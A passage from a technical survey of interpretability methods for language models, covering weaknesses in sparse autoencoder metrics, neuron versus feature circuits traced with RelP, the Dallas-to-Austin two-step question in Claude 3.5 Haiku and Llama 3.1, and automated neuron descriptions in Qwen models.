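
loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with ablation − original loss).

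This score can be high even when the reconstruction makes the model's predictions substantially worse, as with the GPT-4 SAE described earlier. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction, and 13.0 when zeros replace the activations. The score is 98%, but the probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 18% on average (since e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). Replacing the residual stream with zeros erases nearly everything the network has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

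The score also depends on the choice of ablation. Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE scored 0.915 against a baseline of zeros and 0.876 against a baseline of average activations. The reconstruction was the same, but replacing activations with their averages does less damage than replacing them with zeros.

Part of the error occurs where a specific feature is missing, as the "make sure" example shows, and a larger dictionary can reduce this part. Another part occurs because the L1 penalty makes feature strengths too low, which TopK or JumpReLU can reduce. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that some of the error does not break down into linear directions. If so, a larger dictionary of the same kind may never remove all of it.

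Researchers often avoid the damage by adding e back after changing a feature, as Chanin and colleagues did. This keeps the network's behaviour intact and makes the feature's effect easier to isolate. But the network then also relies on e, which nobody has interpreted, so its good performance isn't evidence that the features alone are sufficient.

### Random features and random networks

A more basic worry is that SAEs might score well without finding anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

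When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs activity well may therefore have found nearly all of the true features or almost none.

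Korznikov and colleagues then restricted SAEs for Gemma 2 2B so that parts of them stayed random. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs came close to ordinary ones on every standard test. For example, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and their features were almost as easy to describe. They worked just as well for editing one fact about a city while leaving other facts about it unchanged.

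The mild restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, so 0.6 would be a large gain. SAEs with completely frozen directions explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. Learning the directions clearly helps, but most standard scores give little indication of how well an SAE has learned them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these tests, not of SAEs in general.

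Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many cases, a language model could describe the random copies' features about as well as the trained models'. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its input still contains rare and recognisable words that an SAE can pick out.

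One difference was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties, while most features in the random copies continued to respond to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had already shown, using a shuffled one-layer model, that features can be easy to describe without reflecting anything learned.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

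Features could be useful even if they are not the network's own units. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a property from a network's activations. The SAE computes features from the activations, so they contain no extra information. But if they match real concepts, a classifier that uses them should need fewer examples or be less affected by bad ones.

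Classifiers based on SAE features beat ordinary ones on some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not find a way to combine them with ordinary probes that reliably beat combinations of ordinary methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the paper, they add that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. They think some future form of SAE could still be useful.

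Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result on a safety task. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". Members of the team continued to work on SAEs, and later released *Gemma Scope 2*.

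These comparisons, like AxBench's results on steering, are a good reason to try a probe first when looking for a known property. They are weaker evidence about whether features are the network's own units. Researchers train a probe to find one property, but they train an SAE to describe everything in the layer, without targeting any particular property. An SAE's description could therefore be correct even if a probe does better at finding the property being tested.

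### The most active features

Most evaluations give every feature in a dictionary equal weight, although a few features account for a disproportionate share of its activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total feature strength on an input. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total strength, in dictionaries of thousands.

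To test how well descriptions fit, Zhang and Wang gave a language model a feature's description and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven kinds of SAE, including JumpReLU. A broad feature may also be harder to describe even if it doesn't mix unrelated things. But dominant features also did worse in SAEs trained on artificial data, where Zhang and Wang knew the true concepts and did not need a language model to judge.

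Dominant features were also more often redundant, meaning that another feature had nearly the same direction. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active together on only seven tokens, but adding either direction to the network's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. A researcher tracing how the network arrived at "aim" would see two features with much the same effect on the output. The features still carry different information about the input, so whether they are duplicates depends on whether the researcher wants to explain what activates them or what they do.

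### Can several dictionaries be right?

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts, and that SAEs are especially good at finding unknown ones. Someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe, but someone who doesn't yet know what to look for has no labels. An SAE can give them a list of candidates to test by other means. The list doesn't need to be unique for this, and training with another seed may turn up more candidates. However, failing to find a feature for deception would not be evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

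To support this defence, SAEs still need to be compared with other methods of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEs on two tasks of roughly this kind: finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results.

Different dictionaries can also be correct at different levels of detail, since base64 text is a real category and so are the digits within it. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and in their probing tests the best size varied between datasets. Some concepts may not have a unique set of directions. GPT-2's features for the days of the week, for example, form a circle, and any pair of axes at right angles describes a circle equally well. Interventions can sometimes show which level of detail the network uses. If later layers treat base64 digits and letters differently,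 an explanation of those layers needs the finer features; otherwise the single base64 feature is enough.

Absorption is harder to defend in this way. "Starts with S, unless the word is 'short'" is neither a broader nor a narrower version of "starts with S", and it does not match how the network represents the letter. Matryoshka SAEs, which are newer, are designed to prevent such gaps by training nested groups of features and requiring the most general group to reconstruct the activations without the others. Grindrod cites evidence that this reduces absorption. But the general features he sampled from one such SAE, which included forms of "to be" and database management terms, did not seem to him to be basic units of meaning.

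He therefore defends holism, the view that expressions have their meanings through their relations to other expressions. On this view, features are further items alongside words, close to some and far from others, rather than parts that make up the words' meanings. Two spaces with different axes can represent the same meanings if the same words are neighbours in both, so differences between dictionaries are less of a problem for an account of meaning. Holism helps less with explaining mechanism, because each neuron in the next layer responds to one particular weighted sum of its inputs, and an explanation of the network has to get that sum right.

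## Llama 3.1 8B: one computation traced through features and through neurons

SAE features leave out part of a network's activity and vary with the size of the dictionary, but a common reason to use them instead of neurons is that they give smaller circuits. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied how a small language model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

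Arora and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. In their tests, circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of features. They then traced how the model answers a two-step question that researchers at Anthropic had already studied by tracing features in a different model.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

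To find a circuit, a researcher picks a behaviour and a quantity m that measures it. For verb agreement, m is the model's score (logit) for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The researcher then needs to know how much each neuron contributes to m. The direct method, activation patching, replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a matched input, runs the model again and measures the change in m. This takes a separate run for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons.

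Attribution methods estimate all these effects at once. A gradient is the rate at which m changes as a neuron's activation changes, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron. The simplest estimate is

attribution = (activation on the original input − activation on the matched input) × gradient.

This can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the two activations. Integrated Gradients, an older method, therefore averages the gradient over several points between them. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each of which needs its own backward pass.

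The circuit consists of the units with the highest attributions. The same neuron counts as a separate unit at each token, so it can belong to the circuit at one word and not at another. Faithfulness is the share of m that remains when averages replace everything outside the circuit (mean ablation), so the ideal is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when averages replace the circuit itself, so the ideal is 0:

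completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit. Suppose a model prefers "are" to "is" by 4, and either of two groups of neurons is enough to produce this preference. With everything ablated, the preference is 0. A circuit containing only one group has a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1, which looks perfect. But the circuit leaves out the other group, so ablating the circuit leaves the preference at 4, and completeness is also 1.

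### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates from an earlier benchmark. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them.

| Template | Original sentence | Verb | Matched sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
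| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The study compared neurons with features from Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs. Each SAE has eight times as many features as there are coordinates in the vectors it reconstructs.

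The largest improvement came from reading the neurons before the down projection. This gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the MLP's output, as earlier studies had done.

A neuron's contribution takes fewer numbers to represent before the MLP's down projection than after it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the down projection gives it the weights (1, −1, 3, 0.5). The neuron then adds (2, −2, 6, 1) to the MLP's output. Before the projection, a circuit can include this contribution by keeping one number, the activation. After the projection, it has to keep four coordinates, which also carry the contributions of every other neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 such coordinates.

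The attributions fit this explanation. They varied more between neurons than between output coordinates, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the effect than the top few output coordinates did. The top neurons also came from layers throughout the network, while the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the attribution method.

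### How RelP works

Relevance patching, or RelP, runs the model as usual but computes the gradients as if its nonlinear parts were fixed multipliers. Llama's MLPs use the function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28, σ(x) is about 0.22 and the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient method attributes none of the output to the input. RelP fixes the multiplier at 0.22 and attributes the full output, 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28, to the input.

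Each neuron in Llama also multiplies two numbers that both depend on the MLP's input. If they are 2 and 3, the neuron outputs 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first and 3 × 2 for the second, so the total credit is 12, twice the output. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication so that the credit doesn't double each time a path passes through an MLP. It also treats the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants.

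Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 prompts about who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects measured by patching, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient estimate. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

With RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness using about 200 neurons and one backward pass instead of ten. They used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the tests on the original model, so errors in the approximation could have made the circuits worse but not inflated their scores. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were again competitive with SAE features, and a wider SAE made little difference. Neurons also did well when they chose the circuit without matched sentences, which are hard to construct for most behaviours.

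### What the 200 neurons leave out

The neuron circuits cover only the MLPs. The attention blocks keep running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism for agreement. The quantity m also compares only two words, so a circuit could keep the right preference for "are" over "is" and still make some other word the model's most likely next word.

The usual way of counting probably understates the size of SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues followed the standard practice of letting a circuit include an SAE's error term, the part of the activation that its features fail to reconstruct. This term counts as one unit, even though it is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted. Jafari and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream SAEs' error terms in Pythia-70M severely damaged the circuits' performance. Neurons need no error term because their activations together are the layer's activity.

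The templates may also make neuron circuits look more regular than they are elsewhere. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. Each circuit contained the 10% of neurons with the highest attributions, which was more than 20,000 neurons. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Many neurons in these large circuits probably contributed little, but reuse was also low in the smallest circuits tested, which contained 1% of neurons.

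Ablating the few neurons that did recur for a task damaged performance on that task far more than ablating other tasks' recurring neurons did. However, RelP and a version of Integrated Gradients gave largely different circuits for the same task. Of all the neurons in either circuit, only 16% were in both. A behaviour may therefore have more than one small, faithful circuit, and the neurons a researcher uses to explain it may depend on the attribution method.

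### The two-step question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it could rely on a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates which of these Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

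The method's units are the features of a transcoder, which learns to reproduce what an MLP does. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If f(j) is the list of feature strengths at layer j, and D(j→i) contains the weights with which those features write to layer i, then the rebuilt MLP output at layer i is

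ŷ(i) = D(1→i) f(1) + D(2→i) f(2) + … + D(i→i) f(i).

The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

The researchers then build an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and error nodes that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs. They hold attention and normalisation at the values from the original run, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from other nodes. If "Dallas" features contribute 3 to a "Texas" feature, "state" features contribute 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the "Texas" feature receives 3.5. Each contribution is an edge in the graph.

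Removing the least influential nodes typically shrinks the graph tenfold while reducing the behaviour it explains by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. For example, in a graph about an acronym, they merged three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered for that prompt was that the word begins with D. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

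In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" supernode promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". Direct positive edges also run from "Dallas" features to "Austin", so Haiku appears to combine the two-step route with a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the supernodes, then tested the graph by changing the features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

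The swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step. The prompt still mentions only Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why California features lead the model to answer with California's capital. Some of the other measurements are less informative because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which by itself causes some of the effects on features before that layer. They therefore regard effects on the model's answer as the most important evidence.

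### The same question in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the same kind. They traced neurons with RelP, using the sum of the five highest output scores as m, and kept neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of that total. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every task and at many tokens. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found.

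| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Capitals, in all four cases |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", for one of them |

They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's most likely answer, and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For instance, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

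*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that replaces most of the manual work. For each neuron, it calculates how much every input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models then write the labels.

The program divided the neurons for all 50 questions into 64 groups. Before any intervention, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group related to capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

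These results make it less likely that the researchers saw the six groups only because they were looking for them. But the groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the next nearest one on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19. The researchers also chose the number of groups themselves.

### How similar are the two traces?

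The feature and neuron analyses of the two-step question seem to agree, but they used different models and slightly different prompts. Their agreement is good evidence that both models use an intermediate representation of the state, but weaker evidence that features and neurons describe a given model equally well. Testing that would require tracing the same prompts in one model with both methods.

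Selecting units by hand also made the traces look more alike. Arora and colleagues already knew which groups had been found in Haiku when they picked their 23 neurons, 9% of those they had traced. They also chose a steering strength for each group. Lindsey and colleagues heavily simplified their published diagrams and chose the strength of their interventions. In both studies, the interventions show that the selected units affect the answer, but not that the same explanation fits the rest of the circuit.

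The transcoder adds another source of error, because its features belong to a replacement for the MLPs. In an 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs entirely with a transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. This test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident. Error nodes restore the original model's output for the prompt being traced, but they do not guarantee that the model and its replacement respond to an intervention in the same way. One layer after an intervention, the changes it caused in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over later layers.

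Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model. But RelP also relies on a simplified version of the network when it assigns credit, and both methods hold attention fixed, so neither can explain why a model attends to a particular word. For example, a model may complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

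Neither study shows that tracing usually works this well. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. Arora and colleagues give no comparable estimate, and they took most of their tasks from earlier studies, so they already had some idea of what to look for.

The state capitals are a particularly favourable case. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B into supernodes. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions. The sorting model also had the question as input, so it could have inferred which group to expect. However, suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so the grouped features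 did affect Gemma's answers.

Patel and colleagues applied the same program to 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Another model selected ten of the resulting graphs for human review, and the researchers found two of them interesting. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so the program's overall success rate is unknown. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already found.

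### Small circuits and readable circuits

Equal sparsity means a researcher has to examine about as many neurons as features. Features are therefore not necessary for a small circuit, which removes one argument for learning a dictionary. Equal sparsity does not show that each neuron is as easy to understand as a feature, or that each neuron represents only one thing. A neuron with several unrelated roles can be essential to a circuit where only one of those roles matters.

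Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored substantially better than neurons on automated tests of how easy the units are to understand, even when only strong neuron activations were counted. Arora and colleagues object that this study did not try the simplest alternative for tracing, which is to keep all the neurons and select them by attribution. That objection applies to the size and accuracy of the resulting graphs, but it does not explain the difference in readability.

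Some of Llama's neurons have clear roles that their descriptions miss. One of the most important neurons for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase is described as responding to "podem", Portuguese for "they can", on its positive side and to objects or concepts on its negative side. Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves and found that the negative side responds to plural subjects in English, which is what the task requires.

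Addition gives an even clearer example. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found a neuron whose attribution could distinguish a sum ending in that digit from one that didn't with at least 90% accuracy. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions the format of years and US presidents. Features can be misinterpreted in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake because they could check the feature on every sum, which is impossible for most topics.

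A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, which far outnumber the neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions and removed connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to retain just over 80% of the behaviour. They acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

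Cross-layer features can make the connections easier to follow. In one graph about capitals, a set of features in the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features from single-layer transcoders. But the longer chain also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The original model may work this way, and the simpler graph doesn't show this interaction.

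Grouping neurons makes a circuit shorter, but the group labels need testing. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to study a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Without steering, 28% of its replies were harmful. Ablating a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. Ablating another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced it to 0%, and doubling that group's activations raised it to 38%, both the opposite of what the label suggests.

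## Qwen3.6 and Llama 3.1: describing single neurons one at a time

A circuit of about 200 neurons is of little use to people unless they know what each neuron does. Researchers began generating descriptions of neurons automatically in 2023, with poor results. In November 2026, Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic published much better results for recent language models. Other researchers dispute how widely these results apply and whether they help anyone understand a whole model.

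### Low scores in 2023

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was strongly active and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate run, it used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

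This score barely penalises a description for missing weak activations. Suppose a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the prediction is 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the description missed one of the two active tokens. Most neurons still scored badly. Cammarata, who started the project, says that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by its loosest measure, which required a correlation of 0.7 on passages that included some of the neuron's strongest activations. On random text alone, the share was about 0.2%.

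Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly. They read a description such as "days of the week" as the claim that the neuron is active on all days of the week and on nothing else. By this standard, the description would fail badly if the neuron were active on six of the seven days and on six unrelated words, because half of the words that activate it are not days. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether this changed how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

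Either these neurons had no short description, or GPT-4 failed to find one. GPT-4 usually worked from a handful of passages and could not run experiments. The newer studies use AI agents that can run them, so part of the improvement since 2023 may come from better descriptions. Another part may come from different models.

### The strongest activations in Qwen3.6

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The paper is the technical companion to the essay by Cammarata, who is also a co-author of the paper. It considers three ways neurons could have been unusable: they might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, respond strongly to too many different things, or have descriptions too vague to predict anything.

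The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A further expert, the shared expert, processes every token. A neuron's activation in any of these MLPs is the product

activation = SiLU(g) × u,

where g (the gate) and u are two weighted sums of the same input. If g is 4, SiLU(g) is about 3.93, so the gate is open and the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u. If g is −4, SiLU(g) is about −0.07 and the activation stays close to zero unless u is very large. Each neuron can therefore have two separate roles, one for each sign.

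When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Some of this is guaranteed, since removing the weakest activations does less damage than removing random ones along almost any axes. As a rough baseline, if a layer's activations followed a bell curve, as they roughly would after a random rotation, the strongest 7.8% would hold about 38% of the total squared activity. Removing the remaining 62% of squared activity would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. The result is some evidence that the neuron axes are special in this model, but it does not show that a person can understand the activations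 that remain.

### Sorting a neuron's activity by circuit

Researchers usually decide whether a neuron is polysemantic by comparing the passages that activate it and judging whether they have anything in common. Tigges and colleagues instead traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Two very different passages belong to the same mode if the neuron receives its input from the same places and passes its output to the same places.

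Cammarata's essay gives an example of why later neurons matter. One neuron in a language model responds to the Titanic, and an automated tool also listed several unrelated functions for it. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

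Modes are a better guide to mechanism than a person's sense of which passages belong together. But the number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together. The method also describes each neuron by its neighbours. If a group of connected neurons all responded to both cats and cars, passages about either could activate the same circuit and count as one mode. That mode would correctly describe how the neuron is connected, but it wouldn't show that the mode covers two subjects.

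### Three tests of a description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy contrast because even a description as loose as "geography" is enough to distinguish a passage about Colorado from one about cooking. The score is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a description would cause in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the language model misjudges 5% of both active and inactive passages. It would flag about 50 inactive passages for each active one.

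For the simulation test, the model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

share restored = damage repaired by the predictions / most damage that could be repaired.

The score was 73% for the range in which the neuron is strongly active. This is the share of the repairable damage that the predictions undid, so it can be higher than the share of all the damage. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.125, of which at most 0.100 is repairable, and the predictions repair 0.073, the score is 73% but the predictions have undone only 58% of the damage. The test is still much more demanding than the correlation used in 2023, because it weights each error by its effect on the model.

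The last test was whether a model could use a neuron's description to write new text that activates the neuron. The model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be unlikely to produce such passages, and because the passages are new, the description can't have been fitted to them. But a description can pass this test while leaving out half of what the neuron does. If a neuron responds to cats and to cars, an extreme passage about cats will activate it strongly even if the description doesn't mention cars.

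### The rough audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons' sides have one main job, based on preliminary audits of a different model, Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million sides, so this remainder would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 sides.

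These figures count each side of a neuron separately. If the two sides are independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main job on each side. Many of those neurons have two different jobs in total, so ablating such a neuron removes both.

The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron activates strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people close to him. The Titanic neuron activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job changes with this threshold and with what counts as one thing, and that he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. In small samples of strong activations that he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

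He attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to recursive generalisation, as he does in image classifiers. One neuron at first detected the string "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

The audit is the weakest evidence of its kind in this debate because Cammarata both proposed the hypothesis and helped judge the neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical study posted under a pseudonym, announces a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

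### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from a neuron's output. Whatever activates the neuron, it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector w, its column of the down projection, to the residual stream. The multiple is the neuron's activation, so a researcher who can interpret w knows what the neuron contributes.

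They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how fast each later number in the network changes as each coordinate of the residual stream changes. These rates vary with the text, so the lens averages them over many positions to get one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying a vector by J estimates which words the model becomes more likely to say, now or later, if that vector is added to the stream.

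For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, and J's weights are (3, −1) for the word "John" and (1, 1) for "Mary". A neuron with w = (−1, 2) and an activation of −2 adds (2, −4) to the stream. This raises the score for "John" by 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−4) = 10 and lowers the score for "Mary" by 2, since 1 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = −2.

One real neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct works this way. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. The automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". The neuron contributes the same thing in both cases, though someone who compared the two prompts might well call it polysemantic.

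### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap use this approach to answer three objections that had led researchers away from neurons.

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which counts against the objection that neurons are polysemantic. This is a strong result, but it addresses a narrower question than the 2023 studies did. The vector w is the same for every input, so the input can change only the sign and size of what the neuron adds. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative never adds both at once. And a researcher who wants to know when a model will say "John" needs to know which situations activate the neuron.

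Researchers had also found that a model seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This is plausible because all layers add to the same running sum.

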